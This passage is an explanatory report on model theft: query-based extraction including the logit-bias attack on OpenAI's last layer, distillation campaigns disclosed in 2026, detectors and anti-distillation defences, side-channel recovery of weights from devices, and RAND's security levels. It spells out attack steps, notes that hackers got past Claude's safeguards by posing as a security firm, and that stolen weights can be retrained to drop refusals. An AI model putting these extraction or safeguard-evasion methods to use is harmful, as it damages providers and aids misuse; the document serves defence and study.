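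BigML's models were decision trees, which sort an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, so there was no equation to solve. But the confidence value returned with each answer depended on the input's path through the tree, so Tramèr and colleagues used it as a label for the path. They varied the inputs and noted when the label changed. Copying the larger of two trees took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes. At BigML's prices, that many queries cost about 40 cents to $20, depending on the subscription.

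Hiding the probabilities slows extraction but doesn't prevent it. If the payment model returns only "fraud" or "legitimate", switching at a probability of 0.5, the answer changes when x₂ passes 0.5 with x₁ fixed at 0, and when x₂ passes 2.5 with x₁ fixed at 1. The customer can find each point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and 20 queries narrow an interval to about a millionth of its original width. The two points fix the line that separates fraud from legitimate payments. The customer can't tell from the labels whether the weights are 2 and −1 or 4 and −2, but if the bias is doubled along with the weights, every payment gets the same label. For several types of model, the researchers' label-only attacks produced copies that matched the original on more than 99 per cent of possible inputs, using up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that used the probabilities.

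No one opened the file containing the parameters in any of these attacks, and the service had agreed to answer every query.

### The last layer of a language model

Commercial language models are much too large for this kind of algebra, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered one layer of models that OpenAI was selling.

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, most of the network condenses the text so far into h numbers, the hidden values. The last layer multiplies them by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and so gives every token a raw score:

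z = W · g

Here g is the vector of hidden values and z is the vector of scores, which softmax turns into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than h. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and between 4,096 and 8,192 hidden values.

The scores therefore cannot vary independently. For example, suppose a model has four tokens and two hidden values, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Hidden values of (1, 0) give the scores (1, 0, 1, 2), and hidden values of (0, 1) give (0, 1, 1, −1). Hidden values of (1, 1) give (1, 1, 2, 1), the sum of the first two sets of scores. Every other set of scores is also a weighted sum of those two, so an attacker who sees only scores can tell that the model has two hidden values.

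The attack applies this to a real model in three steps:

1. Send more than h random prompts and store the resulting lists of scores as the columns of a matrix Q. Each column is W times some hidden values, so at most h columns are independent.
2. Compute the singular values of Q, which measure how far the columns spread in each independent direction. In exact arithmetic, all of them after the first h would be zero. Rounding makes them tiny instead, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop.
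3. Factorise Q as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values. The first h columns of UΣ equal W · G, where G is an unknown matrix with h rows and h columns.

The unknown G remains because different weights can produce the same scores. For example, doubling every hidden value and halving every entry of W leaves the scores unchanged. Carlini and colleagues proved that queries cannot remove this ambiguity for language models of the usual design. They tested six open models and found h to within one for five of them. For the sixth and smallest, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

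OpenAI's API did not return all the scores. It gave log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. The attacker can add a large bias B to four tokens, which brings them into the top five alongside the model's usual favourite, R. Softmax subtracts the same amount from every score, and this amount cancels when the attacker compares two log-probabilities y:

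z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Each query therefore gives four more scores relative to R. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens takes about 8,000 queries per prompt.

The team extracted the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in total, and found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI confirmed both figures, which had not been public. The team also found the hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, for about $200 and $800, but withheld them at OpenAI's request. They did not try to extract the whole last layer of either version, which they estimated would cost under $2,000 for the cheaper one and about $8,000 for the other.

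The researchers had warned the affected companies, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One such measure is to refuse queries that both set a bias and ask for log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. An attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, then infer the token's score from the bias needed. Removing the bias setting would stop the attack, but honest customers use it to control what the model writes.

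### How much of a network an attacker can recover

The layer is a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, W has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, which is 2 per cent of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, it is 0.4 per cent. The hidden size roughly indicates a model's total size, which companies often keep secret. But Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer and no obvious way to recover the layers before it.

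Researchers can extract some small networks in full, but only ones that use ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output of such a network follows straight lines, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. For example, the output of the one-unit network 3 · max(0, 2x − 1) is flat until x reaches 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 6. An attacker can measure the slope by querying two nearby points and find the kink by searching for where the slope changes. The slope and the kink determine the function, but not whether its weights are 3 and 2 or 6 and 1. By 2023 researchers had extended the approach to networks with more layers.

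Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why this kind of extraction fails on a commercial language model. The input is a sequence of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot change it by a tiny amount to measure a slope. Most language models use smoother functions than ReLU, as well as components such as attention, which these attacks cannot handle. They are also orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted in this way, and their answers have limited precision.

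Progress since then has mostly been in copying models' behaviour. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks on language models, and the only recovery of a commercial model's own weights it describes is this one layer. It also describes a method that identifies a model's family from memory use on the device running it, a form of the physical leakage covered in the next section.

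### Distillation

Distillation avoids these obstacles because it doesn't try to recover the parameters. The copier sends prompts q_i to the target, records the answers r_i, and trains another model to make those answers likely:

maximise Σ log P(r_i | q_i; φ)

The parameters φ belong to the copier's model, which can be smaller than the target and have a different design. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and a competitor can do the same with a model it rents.

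Researchers judge a copy by its accuracy (how well it performs the same tasks) or its fidelity (how closely it reproduces the target's answers, including the wrong ones). Exact extraction gives perfect fidelity, while distillation does not guarantee this but works on models of any size and needs only text output from the target.

Sun and colleagues distilled a single ability, judging the quality of other models' answers. AI developers use such judgements to train new models. A judge can score one answer, choose the better of two or rank a list. Querying it separately for each task would be expensive, so the researchers asked only for scores and used them to work out the comparisons and rankings. Scores for ten answers, for example, give 45 comparisons and a ranking. They tested the method on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At best, the copies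 reproduced 73 per cent of the scores and 87 per cent of the comparisons. Guessing would get about half of the comparisons right.

How much general ability a copier gains is less clear. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six distillation methods in October, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the target and an 8-billion-parameter one as the copy. After 1,000 queries, the best methods produced copies that averaged about 61 per cent on six standard tests. But the simplest method, training directly on the answers, scored 60.7 per cent after 100 queries and 60.5 per cent after 10,000, so the smaller model probably had most of that ability already. One method produced a copy that nearly matched the best accuracy, but its answers were not much like the target's because the method kept only the final answer from each response.

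### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of copying its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all made through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

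Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies reached it through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gave DeepSeek examples for training a model to reason. It also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, the ability that Sun and colleagues later copied. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

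The September figures were much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic named seven companies this time, adding Alibaba, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table gives Anthropic's figures for four of the seven.

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Method described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | A fixed instruction made Claude write out its reasoning before answering |
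| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | Forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Forwarded requests from people using its models through other companies' tools |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | June and July | Rotated accounts and cleaned up Claude's reasoning for use in training |

The forwarding also caused an ordinary breach of confidentiality. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model, and some of the exchanges Anthropic saw contained sensitive information about individuals and multinational companies. Anthropic said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers about the forwarding.

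The US government made similar accusations. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

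The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Alibaba did not respond to questions from the state-run newspaper Global Times after Anthropic first accused it in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, who attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and said distillation is common across the industry. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, one of the companies Anthropic later named.

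Distillation is common, as Tian says and Anthropic agrees. The dispute is about permission. Anthropic's terms forbid this use, and the accounts were fraudulent. The evidence for who was behind the accounts comes largely from Anthropic's own records, such as network addresses and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports US limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation undermines them. The agencies' advisory makes the accusations more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on the same records.

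The totals also do not show how much the copying helped. Some of the forwarded requests served customers and may never have become training data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much China's AI sector depends on distillation. The October experiments cannot show this either, because Alibaba's campaign was about 15,000 times larger than the largest experiment.

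### Detecting a copier

A single distillation query usually looks like normal use. Anthropic gives the example of a request for a data analyst's insights with complete reasoning, which becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The 24,000 accounts in the February report averaged about 670 exchanges each, which is not unusual for a busy customer. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 43,000 each, and they all used the same fixed instruction, which allowed Anthropic to link them.

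Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore test traffic in batches. Their detector turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare a batch of 1,500 new queries with past batches of normal ones. MMD adds the average similarity within each of the two batches being compared and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. The result is close to zero if both batches contain the same mix of queries, and higher if they don't.

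In tests on 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, the detector flagged every batch made up entirely of attack queries and only 0.3 per cent of normal batches. It flagged 94 per cent of batches when attack queries made up 10 per cent of the batch, and 59 per cent when they made up 5 per cent. A large provider's traffic could dilute an attack further. Alibaba's campaign peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day, which would be less than 5 per cent of traffic for any service handling more than 60 million a day. The provider would need to group suspicious accounts before running the test.

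The October benchmark, which Liu and Dong also worked on, shows how much the result depends on the attack. The same type of detector flagged every batch from an attack that generated questions from templates and follow-ups, but none from an attack that used a ready-made pool, 80 per cent of which were prompts from real chatbot users. These batches held only 50 queries, so the test was harder. But a copier who sends real people's questions leaves little in the text for any detector to find. Providers can also look at payment methods, timing and network addresses, which helped Anthropic identify DeepSeek's accounts.

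### Making answers less useful for training

A provider can also alter its answers so that a model trained on them learns less. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested three such defences. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) steers the model towards words that should increase the copy's error, DOGe retrains the model's last layer for a similar purpose, and Trace Rewriting rewords each answer before sending it. The table gives the copy's average accuracy after 1,000 queries, this time with both target and copy from Alibaba's Qwen family.

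| How the attacker trains the copy | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on answers to a pool of questions | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| On answers to questions the attack generates | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| By learning to prefer the target's answers to its own | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest reduction was 3.5 percentage points, and two of the nine combinations made the copy slightly better. In these tests, none of the defences weakened the copy enough to deter a competitor.

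Watermarking is meant to prove copying after it has happened. The provider hides a statistical pattern in its answers and checks whether a suspected copy has picked it up. One of the three watermarks tested, Radioactivity, reports a p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least as strong by chance. For the copy trained on generated questions, the p-value was about 3 in 100 million, but it was almost the same for a copy trained on answers with no watermark, so the test would have flagged both. For the copy trained on preferences, the p-value was 0.03 without the watermark and 0.18 with it. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test would have flagged only the copy trained without the watermark.

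A fourth method, DuFFin, compares how two models respond to a set of test questions, without adding anything to the answers. It ranked the real copies below most of the models that had not been copied from the target. The comparison was difficult because some of those models came from the target's own family and would likely resemble it. A company trying to prove a case against a competitor would face the same problem.

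A newer proposal, *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026), leaves each answer's quality unchanged. Language models choose words partly at random, so asking the same question twice usually gives different answers. Under the proposal, the provider chooses the random numbers used for each account. A customer with one account gets fresh numbers every time and notices no difference. When several accounts ask similar questions, they get the same numbers and therefore similar answers.

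In the simplest version, which ignores the content of the question, K accounts that each send T requests together receive only T different answers instead of KT. The gap between the copy's error on its training data and its error on new data then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). For a copier with 50 accounts, this makes the gap about seven times as large. The real method takes the question into account, so different questions still produce different answers, and its effect depends on how narrow the copied task is. Diao and colleagues found that the method made copies worse at mathematics, programming and generating images. The October benchmark did not include the method.

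Stronger protection on one model can also lead copiers to target another. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported that Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found the defences too difficult and moved to the older Opus 4.6.

### Preparing attacks on a copy

An attacker can also use a copied model to prepare attacks on the original. Tramèr and colleagues called extraction a "stepping stone to evasion" because someone who has copied a spam or fraud filter can use the copy to search for inputs that get past the filter, without sending suspicious queries to the original.

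In the payment model, an input of (0.2, 0.8) gives a total of 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.1, just above zero, so the model classifies the payment as fraud. An attacker who knows the weights can see that lowering x₁ and raising x₂ will reduce the total. Changing each by 0.05 gives (0.15, 0.85) and a total of −0.05, so the payment passes. The copy doesn't have to be exact. If it had weights of 1.6 and −1.3 and a bias of 0.8, all three numbers would be wrong, but the attacker would make the same change because both weights have the right sign.

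With many inputs, a copy can be wrong about a large share of the signs and still be useful. Suppose the attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in the direction the copy indicates. If the original's weights all have size w, and the copy has the right sign for a share a of them, the original's total moves by

ε · n · w · (2a − 1)

The linear ballot model had 2,000 inputs, and noise of 16/255 moved its total by about 6.3 when the attacker knew the sign of every weight. Noise based on a copy with three-quarters of the signs right would still move the total by about 3.1. If the copy had only half the signs right, the noise would be no better than random.

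Researchers call this effect transfer, and it varies widely. False grid readings prepared on a surrogate often evaded the original detector, whereas attacks on one heat-exchanger model rarely worked on the other designs. To prepare such attacks, an attacker needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the original, so fidelity matters more than accuracy. A distilled model that solves the same problems may still make different mistakes.

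### Secrecy and public inspection

The risk of copying gives providers a reason to reveal less, but honest users sometimes need the same information. An election office that wants staff to review doubtful marks needs the model's confidence values, which made Tramèr and colleagues' fastest attacks possible. Claude's written reasoning is valuable to a competitor, but a customer may also want to read it to check an answer.

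Some models depend on secrecy. Spammers can use a spam filter's published weights to find out which words to avoid. More information about a model makes attacks easier to prepare, and Carlini and colleagues note that OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld the design of GPT-4. Even if a determined customer can copy a model whose weights are private, that customer has to spend money and send queries that the provider might notice.

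The argument for inspection is that outsiders find faults the owner missed. Researchers who studied ballot scanners could trace misleading test results to rounding errors because they had the parameters. Federal voting guidelines already require some disclosure.

Cryptographers resolved a similar conflict by publishing their algorithms and keeping only a short key secret. If the key leaks, the owner replaces it. A trained model has no separate key because its parameters contain both the method and the secret. Replacing them means training the model again.

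A compromise is to give full access to examiners who agree to keep the parameters private. Carlini and colleagues did something similar when they obtained OpenAI's permission, deleted the extracted weights and published the method. They argued that others would find the method anyway, as another team did at about the same time. Under such an arrangement, the public has to trust the examiners, which may be acceptable for a spam filter. Voters have a better safeguard where officials check the count against the paper ballots, because this check works whether or not anyone has seen the scanner's weights.

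## Recovering parameters from a device's power use and emissions

Many models run inside a product instead of on their owner's servers, where customers can only query them. A security camera, a car or a drone has to react quickly, sometimes without a network connection, so the manufacturer stores the weights in the device. Anyone who buys, steals or repairs the device can open it and measure the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions while it runs. Both depend slightly on the numbers the chip processes. An attacker can use this leakage, called a side channel, to work out the weights without a password or access to the file that holds them.

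Utilities are starting to install such devices in unattended places. The meter manufacturer Aclara plans to build an AI module based on Nvidia's Jetson platform into a smart meter, according to T&D World. In *Itron and Nvidia bring AI to grid edge*, Rogerson (2026) reports a demonstration in which Jetson hardware analysed data from grid equipment to detect faults and wildfire risks. Researchers have attacked models running on two Jetson computers.

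### Correlation power analysis

Cryptographers developed correlation power analysis to recover encryption keys. Applied to a model, it works as follows:

1. Run the device on many known inputs and record its power use or emissions each time. Each recording is called a trace.
2. Guess the value of one weight, and calculate the number the chip would produce by multiplying that weight by each input.
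3. Predict the power use from that number. One rule counts the 1s in its binary form (the Hamming weight). Another counts the bits that flip when the new number overwrites the old one (the Hamming distance).
4. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the measurements. A value of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.
5. Repeat for every possible weight and keep the best match.

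Suppose the secret weight is 5 and the attacker tries 3, 5 and 9, counting the 1s in each product.

| Input | Measured power | Prediction for weight 3 | Prediction for weight 5 | Prediction for weight 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 6.1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Correlation | | −0.08 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

The chip adds each product to a running total:

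z_(i+1) = z_i + w_i · x_i

Once the attacker knows the first weight, they can calculate the total so far and guess the next weight. Once they know the whole first layer, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the second layer. A wrong guess can therefore cause errors in later guesses.

On a simple chip, a related method called a template attack can recover a weight exactly. The attacker first measures a device with known weights to learn what its power use looks like for each number of 1s, then finds the weight that best explains the target's traces. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a tiny network on a microcontroller. After 50,000 practice traces, the attack recovered one 32-bit weight every time it had at least 263 traces of the target. The practice traces came from the same board, whereas a real attacker would need a second device,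 which might behave slightly differently. The recovered weight was also the first one the chip used, which is the easiest to isolate.

Graphics processors are harder to attack because they do many calculations at once. In *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023), the attacker opens a Jetson computer and holds an electromagnetic probe over the chip. Collecting traces took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the newer Jetson Orin Nano. Each weight then took five or six minutes to calculate. At six minutes each, a network with 550,000 weights would take about six years on one machine, although an attacker could divide the work among many.

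### An attacker with perfect measurements

Most earlier studies recovered a few weights from the first layers, and some used networks with random weights instead of trained ones. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues examined whether the method could copy a complete trained network. They gave the attacker simulated, noise-free traces containing the exact number of flipped bits at every step. The attacker also knew the network's design.

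The attack targeted three networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. For comparison, the team simulated the same attack on AES, a standard encryption method.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES key | – | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Simple network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
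| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

The AES figure is for recovering the exact key, while the figures for the networks are for making a copy that classifies photographs about as accurately as the original. Even 150,000 traces did not reveal every exact weight of the eight-layer network. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 GPU hours, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

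Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, which suggests that depth matters more than size. But three networks are little evidence for an exponential rule, and the 200,000 traces for ResNet-18 are only a lower limit.

### Rounding

A small change in a neural network weight has a small effect on the result, and rounding can remove that effect completely, whereas a small change in a good cipher's key changes many bits of the result.

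The networks in the study used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers widens as the numbers grow, from about 0.0005 between 0.5 and 1 to about 0.008 between 8 and 16. Suppose the running total is 10, the input is 1, and the attacker has to choose between weights of 0.5 and 0.5005. The first gives a new total of 10.5, and the second gives 10.5005, which the chip rounds to 10.5. The predicted power use is the same for both weights, so the attacker can't tell them apart from this trace.

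For the first weight in a calculation, the correct value and its nearest neighbour gave the same result for roughly a quarter of inputs. The share was about half for the second weight and approached 100 per cent for later weights as the running total grew. An attacker therefore needs many more traces for later weights, to find the few inputs that distinguish the two values.

### Falling variability in deeper layers

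Correlation also requires inputs that vary. If an input to a layer is always zero, its product with the weight is zero whatever the weight is, so the traces contain no information about that weight. A classifier discards the details of a photograph until only its category remains, so the numbers reaching the deeper layers vary less and less. Encryption, by contrast, makes data look more random.

The choice of inputs therefore affects the error rate, which was much higher in the deeper layers with random pixels than with real photographs. Image networks apply the same weights at many positions in a picture, so Qaiss and colleagues also chose the position with the most varied inputs for each weight. This allowed them to copy VGG-11, whereas the attack failed with a fixed position, even with 40,000 traces.

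### Why an approximate copy is easier

The rounding that hides a weight's exact value also makes small mistakes in recovering it harmless, whereas one wrong digit makes an encryption key useless. If a wrong weight changes a product slightly, the change often disappears when the chip adds the product to a larger total and rounds the result. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, also removes any error in them.

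An approximate copy is enough for most attackers. Against the eight-layer network, adversarial examples prepared on a copy recovered from 5,000 traces worked about as well as those prepared on the original. An attacker who recovers only the first layers can keep them and train the rest on their own photographs. This takes less data than training a whole surrogate, and attacks prepared on the result transferred better to the original.

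### Adding realistic noise

Real measurements pick up noise from the rest of the chip and the measuring equipment. When Qaiss and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 4 bits, the attack on the eight-layer network needed about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. To find a realistic level, they raised the noise in their simulation until the results matched those from BarraCUDA. This gave a standard deviation of 850 bits, while a 16-bit number can flip at most 16 bits.

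At that noise level, 12.24 million traces recovered only 34 per cent of the first-layer weights in a trained EfficientNet image network, and under 2 per cent of the second-layer weights. The BarraCUDA attack had done much better at the same level because it used random weights and calculated each guess from the true values of the earlier weights.

The 850-bit estimate depends on how well the BarraCUDA attack measured and predicted the chip's emissions. A better attack would face less noise.

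### Kraken and leakage at a distance

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, had published such an improvement in March. Three of its five authors also worked on the November study. *Kraken* also targeted a Jetson Orin Nano, but attacked its Tensor Cores, the specialised units that do most of the multiplication in large models.

BarraCUDA predicted the emissions from one calculation at a time. A Tensor Core multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once, so the Kraken attack adds up the predictions for all 16. It can also combine measurements from several moments at which the chip uses the same weight. Kraken recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper reports averages of both 300,000 and 100,000 traces, compared with millions for BarraCUDA. Combining three moments reduced the number of traces needed for one weight to just over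 10,000.

The experiment favoured the attacker, who had a probe close to the chip, knew the network's design and chose the inputs, setting three out of every four to zero so that each result depended on a single weight. The weights were 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values and avoid the floating-point rounding described above. Qaiss and colleagues left integer networks for future work, so the two results don't conflict. The Kraken team did not attack the second layer, so their experiment gives no evidence about whether the attack works on deeper layers.

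In a separate test, the Kraken team placed an antenna 100 centimetres from an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card, with a sheet of glass in between. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model whose weights are public, so the team could check their answers. They targeted one weight in each of three matrices in the first layer. For each of these weights, they assumed the attacker already knew the seven other weights in the same calculation, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. They recorded 2 million traces, running each of 4,000 inputs 500 times.

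The correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third, so the experiment identified one weight exactly, out of about a billion in the model. Without the seven known weights, the attacker would have to guess their combined contribution and hold it constant, which is difficult in a language model. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting this leakage is not yet practical. However, the antenna signal clearly showed how many tokens the model generated.

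### Defences and their costs

Metal shielding would block the leakage that the antenna picked up, according to the Kraken study. It does little against someone who can open the case and remove the shielding.

Encrypted memory prevents an attacker from copying the weights off a storage chip. But the processor has to decrypt the weights to use them, and its calculations still leak information about them through power use and emissions. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) cites a successful attack on a commercial AI accelerator with encryption.

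The device must also store the decryption key, and someone with physical access may have faster ways to get it. In voltage glitching, an attacker briefly disturbs the power supply so that the chip makes an error, such as skipping a security check. According to a Chaos Computer Club talk summary, researchers used this method to take full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer and extract code, user data and a key unique to that hardware.

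Masking hides the numbers during the calculation. The chip splits each secret into two random-looking parts, processes them separately and combines the results at the end. For example, it can store a weight of 77 as 200 and 133, which add up to 77 if the count restarts at zero after 255. It picks a new pair each time, so neither part reveals the weight. Masking has mathematical security proofs under stated conditions, but it needs much more time and chip area. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) cites a masked design for a whole network that took 3.5 times as long to run and used 5.9 times the chip area. Researchers later broke a more efficient version using leakage caused by heat.

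Defences with lower overhead make the measurements harder to interpret. One shuffles the order of the multiplications before each run. The usual shuffling method leaked the order through its own power use, and Puškáč and colleagues' fix adds 0.5 to 4 per cent to a layer's running time, depending on the layer's size. Another defence, MACPruning, randomly skips the less important multiplications. In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) showed that skipped and completed multiplications look different in a trace. They used this difference to separate the two and recovered 96 per cent of the important weights they targeted.

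Most of these defences require changes to the chip or its low-level software, which the owner of a finished product usually can't make. Kurian and colleagues' alternative works on Google's Edge TPU, an AI chip already on the market. The developer trains several versions of each layer, and the device picks one version of each at random for every run. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points, but the models ran 2.6 to 5.6 times more slowly. In one small network, a standard leakage score for the second layer fell from 312 to 101, still far above the 4.5 that evaluators use as the threshold for detectable leakage. A stronger setting brought the score below 4.5 for most of that layer, but not at its peak.

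The surest protection is to keep a valuable model on a server and put a simpler one in the field. The field device then needs a network connection for difficult cases, but a protective system that has to act during a blackout may not have one.

### Equipment at unattended sites

Nvidia responded to BarraCUDA by advising users to prevent physical access. A utility can't do that for a meter on the outside of a house. If every meter of one type contains the same weights, an attacker needs only one and can study it in a laboratory for months. Better locks at a substation would not protect a model's weights if the same model also runs in a device that anyone can remove from a wall.

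A small network with integer weights on a simple processor is the most exposed, and many field devices have little room for anything larger. For a deep network with floating-point weights, the November results suggest that power analysis would probably fail, so an attacker would be more likely to use glitching or a stolen file. None of these studies involved an attack on a working meter or grid controller.

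An attacker who copied a fault detector could search for readings that it misclassifies and then use them against every device with the same model. A utility can prepare by testing the detector against white-box attacks before installing it and by keeping fuses and relays that respond directly to the current.

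## Theft of complete model weights

An intruder or a dishonest employee who copies the file of weights gets the whole model at once. Copying a large language model through its answers gives only an approximation, and measuring a chip's emissions has so far recovered almost nothing of such a model. Theft of the file is an ordinary breach of confidentiality, which encryption, access lists and logs are meant to prevent. But the people harmed may have no connection with the company that lost the file. For example, a stolen model could help someone attack a water utility that has never used AI.

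### What a thief gains

In a report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) argued that the weights are the product of everything a developer has spent on data, computing and research. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up two terabytes. Holding it in memory takes about 25 of the 80-gigabyte processors common in data centres, which most hobbyists can't afford but a government or a criminal group can.

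A thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Providers run software that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse, but this software stays on their servers. They also train the model to refuse harmful requests, and although the stolen weights include the effects of that training, a thief can undo them with further training. In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo, two of the RAND report's authors, called removing many such safeguards "fairly straightforward" for someone with access to the system.

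Finally, someone running a stolen copy of a model has no account for the provider to ban, and nobody else sees their requests, whereas a provider can detect and stop misuse of its own service. In 2025 hackers used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies, with few successes, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group was probably responsible. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a legitimate security firm. But Anthropic could see what they were doing, and over ten days it banned their accounts and warned the organisations affected, as SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported.

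An owner can change a leaked password but can't recall or disable a stolen copy of a model, and anyone who has the copy can make more. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited news reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

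RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Many are familiar, such as exploiting unpatched software, using stolen passwords or finding a second, less protected copy of the file. Others involve a supplier, a bribed or blackmailed employee, or an armed break-in. The list also includes distillation, model extraction and side channels. Attackers have used the great majority of these methods in practice, though not necessarily against AI companies.

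The experts rated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. Eight routes were probably infeasible for attackers less capable than leading state-backed groups. RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, multi-factor authentication, regular updates |
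| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and company insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
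| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. SL4 includes confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in 2024 the technology was not ready for routine use.

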